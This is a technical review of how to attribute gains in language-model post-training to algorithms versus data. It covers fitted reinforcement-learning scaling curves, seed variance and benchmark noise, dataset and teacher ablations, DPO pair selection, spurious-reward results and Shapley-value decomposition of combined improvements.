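Comparing scores at a single point in training can be misleading, because a method that learns quickly may also stop improving early. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore compared learning curves. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), largely on an 8-billion-parameter model and a public set of mathematics problems called Polaris-53K. They held back 1,000 of the problems for testing, and after every 100 training steps they had the model answer each of these 16 times. They found that the share of correct answers, R, follows

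R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, most of which goes on writing answers. The other symbols describe the shape of the curve:

- R0 is the score at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the score that the model would approach with unlimited compute.
- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. When C equals Cmid, the denominator is 2.
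- B sets how steeply the score rises. With a larger B, the model gets from a small part of the gain to most of it over a narrower range of compute.

Khatri and colleagues began with a basic recipe, close to GRPO with DAPO's asymmetric limits on ρ, and changed one choice at a time. Replacing the DAPO loss with CISPO, or with GSPO, which computes one ratio for the whole answer, raised the ceiling considerably. The software that writes the answers and the software that updates the weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts ρ. To reduce this mismatch, they computed the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs, and the ceiling, A, rose from 0.52 to 0.61. They report that the curriculum and the methods of averaging the loss and scaling the rewards mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling.

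Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into a single recipe, ScaleRL, and reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the ceilings (A) of all the variants were within about 0.02 of each other, which is also the margin of error they estimated from three identical runs. Going back to the DAPO loss lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but left A roughly unchanged. Removing the 32-bit repair made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although the repair still helped a larger one.

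The repair therefore added nine percentage points in the basic recipe and almost nothing in the finished one. Khatri and colleagues explain that it mostly helps GRPO- and DAPO-style losses, which numerical errors can destabilize. The repair alone raised the basic recipe's ceiling to 0.61, which is also the ceiling of the finished recipe with all its other changes. Adding up the gains from the separate experiments would greatly overstate their combined effect. Even with the data fixed, the size of an algorithmic gain depends on how good the recipe already is.

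### Different ceilings break the compute measure

The curve also makes it possible to calculate a compute-equivalent gain. To find the compute that a method needs for a score R, first rearrange the formula:

(Cmid / C)^B = (A − R) / (R − R0)

Solving for C gives

C = Cmid × ((R − R0) / (A − R))^(1/B)

As R approaches A, the denominator A − R shrinks to zero and the required compute grows without limit.

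Consider an old method with a ceiling of 0.52 and a new one with a ceiling of 0.61, as before and after the 32-bit repair. For illustration, let both start at R0 = 0.30 with B = 1 and the same Cmid. The gain then simplifies to (0.61 − R) / (0.52 − R):

| Score to reach | Old method's compute (in units of Cmid) | New method's compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 1.75 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
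| 0.51 | 21 | 2.1 | 10 |
| 0.519 | 219 | 2.4 | 91 |
| 0.52 or more | no amount is enough | 2.4 or more | undefined |

A paper could truthfully report any of these gains for the same two methods. At 0.52 and above, Byrnes's description "not really quantifiable" applies, because the difference in ceilings is easy to state but has no equivalent in compute.

Curves fitted to two actual ScaleRL runs show that the gain can be below 1 at one score and above 1 at a higher one. With the standard limit on answer length, A is 0.610, B is 1.92 and Cmid is 2,542 GPU-hours. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, A is 0.645, B is 1.89 and Cmid is 11,272 GPU-hours. If both runs start at 0.30, again an illustrative value, the standard run reaches 0.50 after about 3,500 GPU-hours and the run with the longer limit after about 13,400. The longer limit has a gain of 0.26 at that score, so it looks worse. The curves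 cross at around 35,000 GPU-hours, and only the longer limit can take the model above 0.61.

### How firm are the ceilings?

These calculations depend on the ceiling, A, which researchers have to extrapolate. Khatri and colleagues tested their extrapolation on a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run leveled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same points, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a perfect score of 1.0.

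The evidence for the ceilings of 0.52 and 0.61 is weaker. Khatri and colleagues ran most of the early experiments for only about 4,000 GPU-hours and excluded the first 1,500 from their fits. The basic recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of its answers hit the length limit. Its low ceiling may partly reflect a run that was close to becoming unstable.

Others warn against reading much into ceilings from short runs. According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers can't identify the ceiling reliably unless training continues until the score levels off. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses the same type of curve, but only as a supplement to long runs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most runs end long before the plateau and uses a simpler formula for them:

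R = R0 + b × log(C / Cref)

Here b is the slope and Cref is a reference amount of compute. This line has no ceiling. If two methods have the same slope and differ only in Cref, the compute-equivalent gain is the same at every score. Both formulas fit the observed runs well, so short runs may not be enough to tell whether a new rule saves a fixed share of compute or makes higher scores possible.

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) proposes that data, graders and context length can raise the performance ceiling, while the loss, sampling and numerical precision more directly affect efficiency. ScaleRL's later experiments are consistent with the claim about algorithms, but its early ones aren't, because changing the loss and the precision moved the ceiling. Neither set of experiments tests the claim about data, since the training problems stayed the same.

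### Unequal tuning and longer answers

A new method may outperform an old one only because its developers tuned the new method and left the old one on its default settings. Khatri and colleagues found that changing DAPO's upper limit on ρ changes its performance ceiling, whereas CISPO performed about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO did poorly with its published limits and needed a range about ten times as wide, so an experimenter who tried only the published limits would have underrated it.

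Lian found the same sensitivity in GRPO, which includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A penalty strength of 0.0075 to 0.01 worked best, and 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, clearly lowered accuracy. *DeepSeekMath* used a different base model and task, so 0.04 may have been right there.

Chaudhry guarded against this problem by tuning only the rival method, rejection sampling. It was tuned over 27 trial runs with different learning rates and training lengths, while GRPO used a single recipe from earlier work. Even so, the first version of rejection sampling didn't train the model to stop at the end of an answer, and 36 per cent of its validation answers ran into the length limit. Chaudhry noticed the mistake, which would have made GRPO's advantage look larger, and restarted the trials.

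Answer length can affect scores more than any of the algorithms. An unchanged model of 950 million parameters scored 52.2 per cent on a 500-problem version of MATH when Lian limited its output to 2,500 tokens, and 73.4 per cent when the limit was 16,000. The update rule also influences length, and in Lian's experiments DAPO led to longer answers than GRPO. A tight limit therefore lowers the score of a model trained with the rule that produces longer answers, while a generous limit gives that model extra computation at test time.

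In Chaudhry's experiment, the length limit put GRPO at a disadvantage because its models wrote longer answers. GRPO still led by 6.0 to 7.8 points on the main test when every truncated GRPO answer was counted as wrong and every truncated answer from the other method as right. On a harder test, the limit cut off 20 to 55 per cent of GRPO's answers, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from that test.

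### What size of difference can a study detect?

Language models normally choose their tokens partly at random, so a model's score varies between runs of the same test. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each and changed only the seed, the number that determines the random choices. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The largest were on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have only 30 and 40 problems. One AIME problem is therefore worth 3.3 points. Moving a model to different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

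Several published gains disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the tests. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 averaged 28.7 per cent on AIME 2024 over ten seeds. The Open-RS team had trained this model further with reinforcement learning and reported gains of 10 to 15 points on mathematics benchmarks, but their three versions averaged 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 per cent. Of the models trained from this starting point, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the benchmarks, with 37.0 per cent on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning did produce significant gains when applied to ordinary base models, so the result is mainly a reason for caution about small improvements to models that already reason well.

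Newer models show the same variation. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports AIME 2024 scores for an unchanged Qwen3-1.7B with three seeds, each averaged over eight attempts per problem. The scores range from 42.9 to 47.5 per cent. When they are averaged over four contests, the range narrows to between 34.0 and 35.3 per cent.

If each test score has a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7 points. A gap between two models has to exceed about 14 points, or two standard deviations, to be unlikely to arise by chance. Averaging ten tests of each model lowers that threshold to about 4.5 points.

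Repeated testing can't remove the variation between training runs, however. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents that move through small grid worlds, separates the sources of error in a way that also works for language models. For n training runs, m test problems and k attempts per problem, the variance of the average score on a fixed test is

V_run / n + V_run×problem / (n × m) + V_attempt / (n × m × k)

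V_run is the variance between training runs, V_run×problem is the variance from runs that happen to be good at different problems, and V_attempt is the variance from random choices during testing. Only more training runs can reduce V_run, and they are the most expensive part of the experiment.

The variation between seeds differs widely across studies. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed and scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This spread was larger than the effect of any change to the data or the recipe in the same study. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which compares two reward objectives, the measured effect of one objective changed sign between seeds. By contrast, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations of at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on programming tasks, and 0.7 to 1.0 points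 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

Changing the seed may not capture all the variation either. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) found that the training seed accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in its agents' results. Most of the rest came from which batch of base-model attempts the agents trained on, and from unexplained differences between runs. Chaudhry's three rejection-sampling runs all used the same batch of base-model answers, so their spread probably understates the uncertainty.

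With three runs per method and a standard deviation of 4.4 points, as in the fine-tuning example, a difference has to exceed about 7 points to be distinguishable from random variation between runs. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a difference of less than one point is enough. Detecting a one-point difference in the noisier setting would take about 155 runs per method.

Chaudhry counted a difference only if it exceeded twice the spread between runs, a threshold of 1.6 to 5.8 points depending on the comparison. Testing the same model on another machine shifted its score by up to 2.3 points. GRPO's lead of 8.4 to 10.9 points exceeds both the threshold and this shift. The one-point differences that Carrino and colleagues found between GRPO and its simplified version would be too small to count. The two rules may still differ in quality, because a study with three runs per method will often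 miss a real gain of a point or two. A lab that finds several such gains could make substantial progress if they add up.

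## How much changes when only the data, the tasks or the grader change?

The reverse experiment keeps the base model and the update rule fixed and changes the data, the tasks or the grader. This often moves scores by ten points or more, whereas closely related update rules mostly differed by one or two. Part of that contrast comes from the choice of alternatives, though. PPO and GRPO are both methods that experts already think are good, while a set of 27 sources of practice problems will probably include some bad ones. The gap between the best and worst sources tends to grow with the number tried, so a comparison with a sensible default, such as a random choice of problems, is usually more informative.

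### OpenThoughts, one stage at a time

OpenThoughts is an open project that builds SFT datasets for reasoning models. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments from the project. The researchers fine-tuned the same model in every experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, normally on 31,600 examples, and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. They changed one stage of the data pipeline at a time and kept the best option when they moved to the next stage. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers, except in experiments that compared teacher models.

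| Stage | Alternatives | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Source of code questions | 27 sources | 38.8 with the best, 21.6 with the worst |
| Mixing code sources | The best 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 | 41.3 with two, 36.4 with sixteen |
| Filtering questions | Various filters against a random choice | About 6 points above random for code, 4 for mathematics |
| Answers per science question | 1, 4 or 16, with or without removing duplicates | 34.2 to 36.2 |
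| Filtering mathematics answers | Various filters against a random choice | 41.6 at random, 41.1 with the best filter |
| Teacher for code | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 44.2, 42.3 and 29.0 |

The source of the questions mattered most, with a gap of 17.2 points for code. But the three best code sources scored 38.8, 38.4 and 37.7, so avoiding a bad source helped much more than choosing among the top three. Questions written by a language model did about as well as questions written by people.

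The question filters are a fairer test because their baseline is a random choice of questions. The best filter for code kept the questions that a language model rated hardest, while the best for mathematics kept those to which a language model gave the longest answers. These simple rules produced gains of 4 to 6 points, larger than most of the differences between GRPO and related algorithms.

Checking the answers and discarding doubtful ones didn't help. It also made little difference whether the 31,600 examples came from many questions with one answer each or from fewer questions with 16 answers each, so a developer who runs out of good questions can still enlarge the dataset by collecting more answers to each one.

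QwQ-32B was the best teacher, even though DeepSeek-R1 beats it by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of exam problems. Students trained on QwQ-32B's answers scored about 2 points higher than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's. With Phi-4-reasoning-plus as the teacher, the average fell by 15 points, nearly as much as with the worst source of questions.

Guha and colleagues then scaled the pipeline to 1.2 million examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.3 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0 for the model of the same size that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Both teams used only SFT, but they started from different Qwen models, so we can't attribute the whole 15-point gap to the better data.

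*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a sequel for agents, found an even wider spread. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 recorded attempts at computer tasks and compared 95 ways of producing the tasks. On 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix bugs in real software, the scores ranged from 0 to 32.3 per cent. The teacher results were again counterintuitive, because GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five candidates on these benchmarks but the worst teacher. The student average was 11.9 with GPT-5.3-Codex as the teacher and 18.2 with GLM-4.7.

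How much a technique helped also depended on how much data there already was. Having a language model rewrite the task descriptions brought no benefit at 10,000 examples. Between 31,600 and 100,000 examples, adding more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping, and rewriting the descriptions started to help. With rewritten descriptions for one of the four task sources, a 32-billion-parameter model's SWE-bench score rose by 7.7 points over that range.

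### What is "quality" in a demonstration?

Most developers choose among datasets that are already decent, and the differences between those are smaller. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on three public collections with the same settings. The base model averaged 41.7 across 14 benchmarks. Fine-tuning raised the average to 47.7 with Orca, 50.3 with the Tülu 3 mixture and 51.4 with SmolTalk. All three datasets therefore added at least 6 points, while the best two differed by about one.

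Each dataset also has strengths that the one-point difference doesn't show. Tülu's examples are 95 per cent single exchanges and are weighted towards mathematics and code, while 70 per cent of SmolTalk consists of longer conversations. Tülu scored 4 points higher on HumanEval, a programming test, and SmolTalk scored higher on the general leaderboards. When Djuhera and colleagues selected only the examples with the highest quality ratings from samples of both, the resulting model was worse at following instructions than the one trained on the Tülu sample, and it did poorly on code. They had to balance the types of task as well. Their final mixture is 14 per cent smaller than Tülu's and matches or beats both originals on key benchmarks.

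In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) tried to find out which measurable property predicts whether an example is useful. Using two base models and two datasets, they sorted the examples by each of four measures and split them into low, middle and high groups with equal numbers of tokens. They trained on each group separately, for 48 runs in all. The best predictor was the length of the answer divided by the length of the prompt. Training on examples with a high ratio gave the lowest prediction error on held-out text, though the scores from a judge model overlapped heavily.

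A more sophisticated measure, the similarity in meaning between prompt and answer, seemed to work on one dataset but not on the other, apparently because it partly tracks the length ratio. In the dataset where it worked, 49 per cent of the examples with the highest length ratios were in the high-similarity group. In the other, 49 per cent were in the middle group, which did best. That group lost its advantage after Necula and colleagues removed the high-ratio examples.

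This suggests that part of the apparent difference in quality is a difference in quantity. The model learns mainly from the answers, so two groups with the same total number of tokens can contain different amounts of material to learn from. The experiment used a single seed and covered only early training, but any study that matches datasets by number of examples or total tokens may have the same problem.

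### Are a thousand examples enough?

In early 2025, two datasets, s1 and LIMO, seemed to show that a small, carefully selected dataset could replace a large one. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), LIMO's developers had three reasoning models solve 2,125 mathematics problems, kept the best solution to each, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the top 800. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) lists several similar results, including one with only ten examples.

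Later work still treats data selection as important but finds that more data also helps. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) found steady improvement from 1,000 to 10,000 examples and no plateau at 500,000, even with random selection. In Guha and colleagues' own comparison, their dataset beat both LIMO and a revised version of s1.

Small datasets may have looked so good partly because developers repeat them many times. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fixed the number of weight updates at 51,200 and varied the number of examples and passes. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 averaged 17 per cent on AIME and GPQA after one pass over 51,200 examples, and 39 per cent after 32 passes over 1,600 of those examples. Unequal tuning doesn't explain the gap, because they had tuned the learning rate for the single pass. Much of the gap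 came from the model learning to finish its answers before running out of space. It finished 24 per cent of them after one pass and 89 per cent after 32.

The same dataset can therefore look weak or strong depending on the number of passes over it, which is part of the training procedure. More examples helped once there was enough repetition and the teacher was good. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, increasing the budget from 6,400 to 25,600 updates raised the best share of problems solved in at least one attempt from 55.0 to 66.6 per cent, while with a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher the same increase lowered that share from 54.0 to 49.5 per cent.

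Kopiczko and colleagues also trained a model only on solutions with wrong final answers. It scored 40.0 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 37.3 per cent after training on correct solutions. They suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems. The finding fits with the failure of answer filtering in OpenThoughts, and with an earlier result in the SFT survey that scrambling a solution's structure does more damage than corrupting its content.

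### Which half of a preference pair matters?

Preference data has two parts that researchers can vary separately, the chosen answer and the rejected one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, started from the Tülu 3 model as it stood after SFT. A reward model graded five answers to each prompt from best to worst, and the researchers trained with DPO on different pairings. These are the AlpacaEval 2 scores on 41,633 prompts from a collection called UltraFeedback, where the starting model scored 12.7:

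| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Changing the rejected answer moved the score by at most 2.9 points, while changing the chosen answer moved it by 10.7. Because a better chosen answer also widens the quality gap between the two, Pan and colleagues measured the two effects separately. Better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant, and a wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen answers were identical.

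Their theory explains why. If DPO reaches its optimum, the trained model gives an answer y a probability proportional to

(share of y among chosen answers / share of y among rejected answers)^(1/β) × probability of y under the starting model

where β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Suppose clear solutions to the baker's problem make up 60 per cent of the chosen answers and 20 per cent of the rejected ones, and the starting model writes them 20 per cent of the time. With β = 1, clear solutions get a weight of (0.6 / 0.2) × 0.2 = 0.6, and all others get (0.4 / 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.4. The trained model writes clear solutions 60 per cent of the time, exactly as often as they appear among the chosen answers. In practice β is usually below 0.1, which exaggerates the ratio, but the model still can't learn a kind of answer that the pairs don't contain.

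These results mostly concern style. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, every pairing in the table scored between 78.6 and 80.8. The grades and the AlpacaEval scores came from models, which may have similar biases. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that DPO depends more on data quality than PPO does, including a comparison of 14 preference datasets by Ivison and colleagues. The effect may therefore differ in size under other update rules.

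### The same reinforcement learning on eight sets of tasks

In the most direct test for reinforcement learning, Raoof and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter agent eight times from the same starting point, changing only the set of tasks. Before reinforcement learning, the agent averaged 15.1 per cent on three benchmarks. The best set of tasks raised this to 21.7 and the next best to 17.4. The other six left it between 14.1 and 16.2. Repeated runs varied by about 2 points, so those six results are hard to tell from no reinforcement learning.

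So the same algorithm produced a gain of 6.6 points or nothing, depending on the training set. The best set contains short programming-contest problems, recast as single functions with automatic tests, and the solutions average about 20 lines. None of the problems requires navigating a large code base, yet the SWE-bench score rose from 23.7 to 35.7. Raoof and colleagues attribute this to the agent replacing loops of searching with a compact routine of exploring, patching and submitting. Each set was run only once, so chance may also have contributed to the result for the best of the eight.

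Choosing among similar tasks can also matter. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* reports that a project called LIMR selected 1,389 of 8,523 mathematics problems by how well they matched the model's learning progress, and that reinforcement learning on those problems worked at least as well as on the full set.

These experiments use base models with unknown pretraining data. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* by pretraining a tiny model of 107 million parameters on artificial stories about people who exchange objects. The model might have to say who has the red ball at the end. The difficulty depends on the number of steps in the ball's history and the number of unrelated events around it. They then trained the model with GRPO on 15 different selections of 220,000 tasks each.

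Selections that varied both kinds of difficulty worked better across the whole range than selections that varied only one. Mixing all levels from the start beat moving from easy to hard in three stages, and six stages did worse still, probably because the model forgot earlier levels. Results at difficulty levels the model hadn't trained on also depended on the type of reasoning. The model kept a good part of its gain there when it had to work out who has the ball, but training often made it worse at reconstructing a missing event, which tests on only the covered levels would have missed.

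### Are more environments better than more tasks?

An agent's training data has several dimensions: the environments, the tasks in them, and the attempts at each task. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied them one at a time. They defined the error L as −log(success rate) and fitted

L = L∞ + K × D^(−α)

where D is the number of environments, tasks or attempts, K is a constant, and L∞ is the error that would remain however large D became. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO on mathematics and code, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the environments therefore removes about 25 per cent of the removable error (1 − 2^(−0.41)), doubling the tasks 16 per cent, and doubling the attempts 7 per cent. Environments and tasks had this effect without any increase in the number of updates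 or, to within 4 per cent, in generated text.

The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and domain. With PPO instead of GRPO, the three exponents were 0.39, 0.24 and 0.11. Changing the update rule hardly affects the result, which is good evidence that it comes from the data. He and colleagues also found that extra tasks barely help when there are few environments. Two runs with the same compute and the same amount of generated text differed by 14 points in success rate because they divided the data differently.

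The exponent depends heavily on what counts as a new environment. It was 0.44 for a different app, website or code repository, 0.28 for a different set of tools within the same one, and only 0.07 for new content in the same environment, such as another bug report for the same software.

Other studies agree on the direction of the effect but not its size. In *Agent-World* (2026), going from no training environments to nearly 2,000 raised the average over four domains from 18.4 to 38.5 per cent, with smaller gains after 500. Part of that gain could come from the extra training data. *CUA-Gym* (2026) kept the number of computer-use demonstrations at 3,000 and found only a modest gain from going from 10 environments to 80. *CLI-Gym* (2026) drew 100 demonstrations from varying numbers of code repositories and concluded that diversity was a key factor.

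For agents that work from images, adding environments can even lower performance. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, trained models on up to 200 types of visual environment with a fixed compute budget, and performance rose and fell as the number of types grew. Models trained on a single environment averaged 48.4, while one model trained on the mixture scored 43.2. With the same environments turned into text, the loss from mixing was only 0.9 points. A subset of 30 environments, chosen to cover many skills with little conflict, outperformed the full pool. The fitted exponents above probably hold only where the environments don't interfere with one another.

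### Changing only the answer key

He et al. changed only the grader, rewarding intermediate steps as well as the final outcome. Each attempt was then equivalent to 1.4 to 2.1 attempts under a reward for the final outcome alone.

Errors in the grader can lower scores by more than that. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a public dataset of database-query tasks, and found mistakes in 372 of the reference answers. Five base models trained on the uncorrected examples scored 5 to 12 points lower than when trained on the corrected ones. In a separate test on mathematics problems with 50 per cent wrong answers, Zhu and Kang tried five newer algorithms, including DAPO. None did clearly better than plain GRPO, and on MATH-500 all scored more than 3 points below GRPO trained on clean data.

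This is compatible with the finding that wrong solutions do no harm in SFT, because a wrong demonstration still shows how to set out a problem, check a step and finish an answer. In reinforcement learning, a wrong answer key rewards attempts that reach the wrong result and discourages those that reach the right one.

### When random rewards work almost as well

A June 2025 result cast doubt on many such comparisons. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and assigned the rewards at random. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they used correct rewards. In the first version of the paper, they also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers and 13.8 from rewarding only the format. These spurious rewards often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

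Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the skill must have come from somewhere else. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code without running it. It did this in 65 per cent of its answers before training and in more than 90 per cent afterwards, and this model's answers are more often correct when they include code.

Shao and colleagues attribute the change to GRPO's clipping limits. With random rewards, the pushes up and down should cancel. But suppose the model gives a habitual word a probability of 0.9. The ratio ρ can't rise above 1 / 0.9 = 1.11, so it never reaches the upper limit of 1.2. It can fall below the lower limit of 0.8, after which clipping blocks further pushes down but still allows pushes up. A rare word with a probability of 0.1 can cross either limit, so clipping restricts it in both directions, and on balance habitual words gain probability.

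Later replies dispute both the explanation and the size of the effect. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argue that most reported starting scores that were too low. With the right prompt format and better answer extraction, the models would have scored much higher before the training, so some of the "gain" is just adaptation to the test format. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama and also concluded that the base model's starting score was probably an underestimate. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, gained very little.

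Memorization is another possible explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grader errors, cites a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6 per cent of them. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8 per cent. On a benchmark that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the Qwen model's internals and argues that training on spurious rewards shifts it towards retrieving memorized answers.

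Zhu and Kang found that at least 16 per cent of the "wrong" answers in Shao and colleagues' data were right, and had often been marked wrong because their format differed from the reference. With those removed, a model trained on wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean answers, and about the same as one rewarded only for format. This correction doesn't affect the result for random rewards, which didn't use the answers.

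*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open. Even among Qwen models random rewards don't always help, as Chaudhry's run on counting problems showed.

### How much of the credit belongs to the base model?

A developer who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a new set of problems with correct answers could have reported a gain of 29.1 points and credited the new data. The random-reward run works as a control because it uses the same problems and update rule and removes only the information in the answers. It still gained 21.4 points. If the effects are additive, which they may not be, this suggests that the information in the answers contributed 7.7 points, only about a quarter of the gain. Zhu and Kang's comparison of clean and wrong answers gives a similar figure of 9.0 points.

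GRPO doesn't explain the remainder either, because the same algorithm did little for Llama. The remainder depended mostly on what the base model had already learned from the text Alibaba chose for earlier training, which means that much of the credit given to the new data belongs to that older data.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this with OLMo 2, whose developers publish intermediate versions. They took one version from the end of general pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, and another after 5 billion further tokens from a selected mixture with more task-focused material. Both versions trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so only the starting model differed. Over 16 runs, the earlier version gained an average of 2.9 points on synthetic arithmetic problems, and the later one gained 13.7. The problems were newly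 generated, so memorized test questions can't fully explain the gains. Results varied greatly between runs, and the highest scores in the paper are far above the averages.

Training with correct rewards showed the same dependence. Two OLMo versions both scored 3.5 per cent before reinforcement learning, but after identical training the best run from one reached 8.5 per cent and the best run from the other reached 55 per cent.

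A good dataset can also look bad on some base models. *CHIMERA* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that already reasoned well. Training on the older OpenThoughts-114K dataset lowered the model's scores, while training on a newer, smaller dataset raised its AIME 2024 score by 5.3 points. When Raoof and colleagues applied agent reinforcement learning to Qwen3-8B without the preparatory SFT, its average score rose only from 2.7 to 3.6 per cent.

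## What happens when data and algorithm are varied together?

Experiments that change only the data or only the algorithm show that each can matter, but not how much each contributes to a joint gain. In the earlier example, a lab's score on word problems rises from 60 per cent to 75 with a new update rule and new training problems together, to 62 with the rule alone and to 68 with the problems alone. Added separately to the old model, the two changes account for 10 of the 15 points. Many ablation studies instead remove one component at a time from the finished model. Removing the new rule lowers the score by 7 points (75 − 68) and removing the new problems lowers it by 13 (75 − 62), for a total of 20. The same four scores therefore give a total a third below the actual gain or a third above it, depending on whether the changes are added or removed. Researchers who build a total from separate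 ablations, as Gundlach and colleagues did for pretraining, have to assume something about how the parts interact.

This happens in practice too. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, combined five changes to the architecture and optimizer of a small language model, always with the same pretraining data. One of them, a gate on the attention layers, lowered the prediction error by 0.019 when added to the plain model, but had no measurable benefit when averaged over 16 combinations with the other changes. Testing it only on the plain model would have made it seem worth adopting. The larger gains mostly added up, with some overlap. Muon, a newer optimizer, lowered the error by about 0.063 without a certain change to the attention layers and by 0.038 with it, assuming more complicated interactions are negligible.

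### Dividing a gain that needs both changes

A crossed design trains every combination. Two datasets and two update rules make four models, and the interaction is

score with both − score with new data only − score with new rule only + score with neither

For the word problems, the interaction is 75 − 68 − 62 + 60 = 5 points. If it were zero, each change would add the same number of points whether it was made first or second, and its share of the total gain would be obvious.

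When the interaction isn't zero, the usual solution is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each change's contribution over all possible orders of making the changes. The new problems add 8 points if they come first and 13 if they come second, so they get 10.5. The new rule adds 2 if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, so it gets 4.5. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) explains that only this method meets four conditions together. The contributions add up to the total, they don't depend on the order, a change that never affects the outcome gets nothing, and the contributions to a sum of outcomes are the sums of the contributions to each outcome.

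With two factors, the method splits the interaction equally, here 2.5 points each. The equal split is a convention, because no experiment can determine how much each change contributes to a gain that needs both. The resulting Shapley value may also be the wrong number for a given decision. For example, a rival that can copy the rule but not the problems will gain 2 points, not the 4.5 that the Shapley value assigns to the rule.

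Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used Shapley values to divide the progress of image classifiers among algorithms, compute and data. For the step from AlexNet (2012) to the later BiT-L, they credit 41 per cent to algorithms, 47 to compute and 12 to data. Epoch AI summarizes the results for the whole field as roughly 45 per cent algorithms, 45 compute and 10 data. "Data" here means the number of training images, so a better selection of the same size would count as algorithmic. Erdil and Besiroglu also used a formula fitted to published models to estimate results for combinations that nobody had trained, such as a 2012 algorithm with a later compute budget.

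Researchers in other fields have run some of the missing combinations. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) compared programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true, running those from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer and those from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, better software had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Millidge, who wrote *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, proposed such a swap for language models in 2025.

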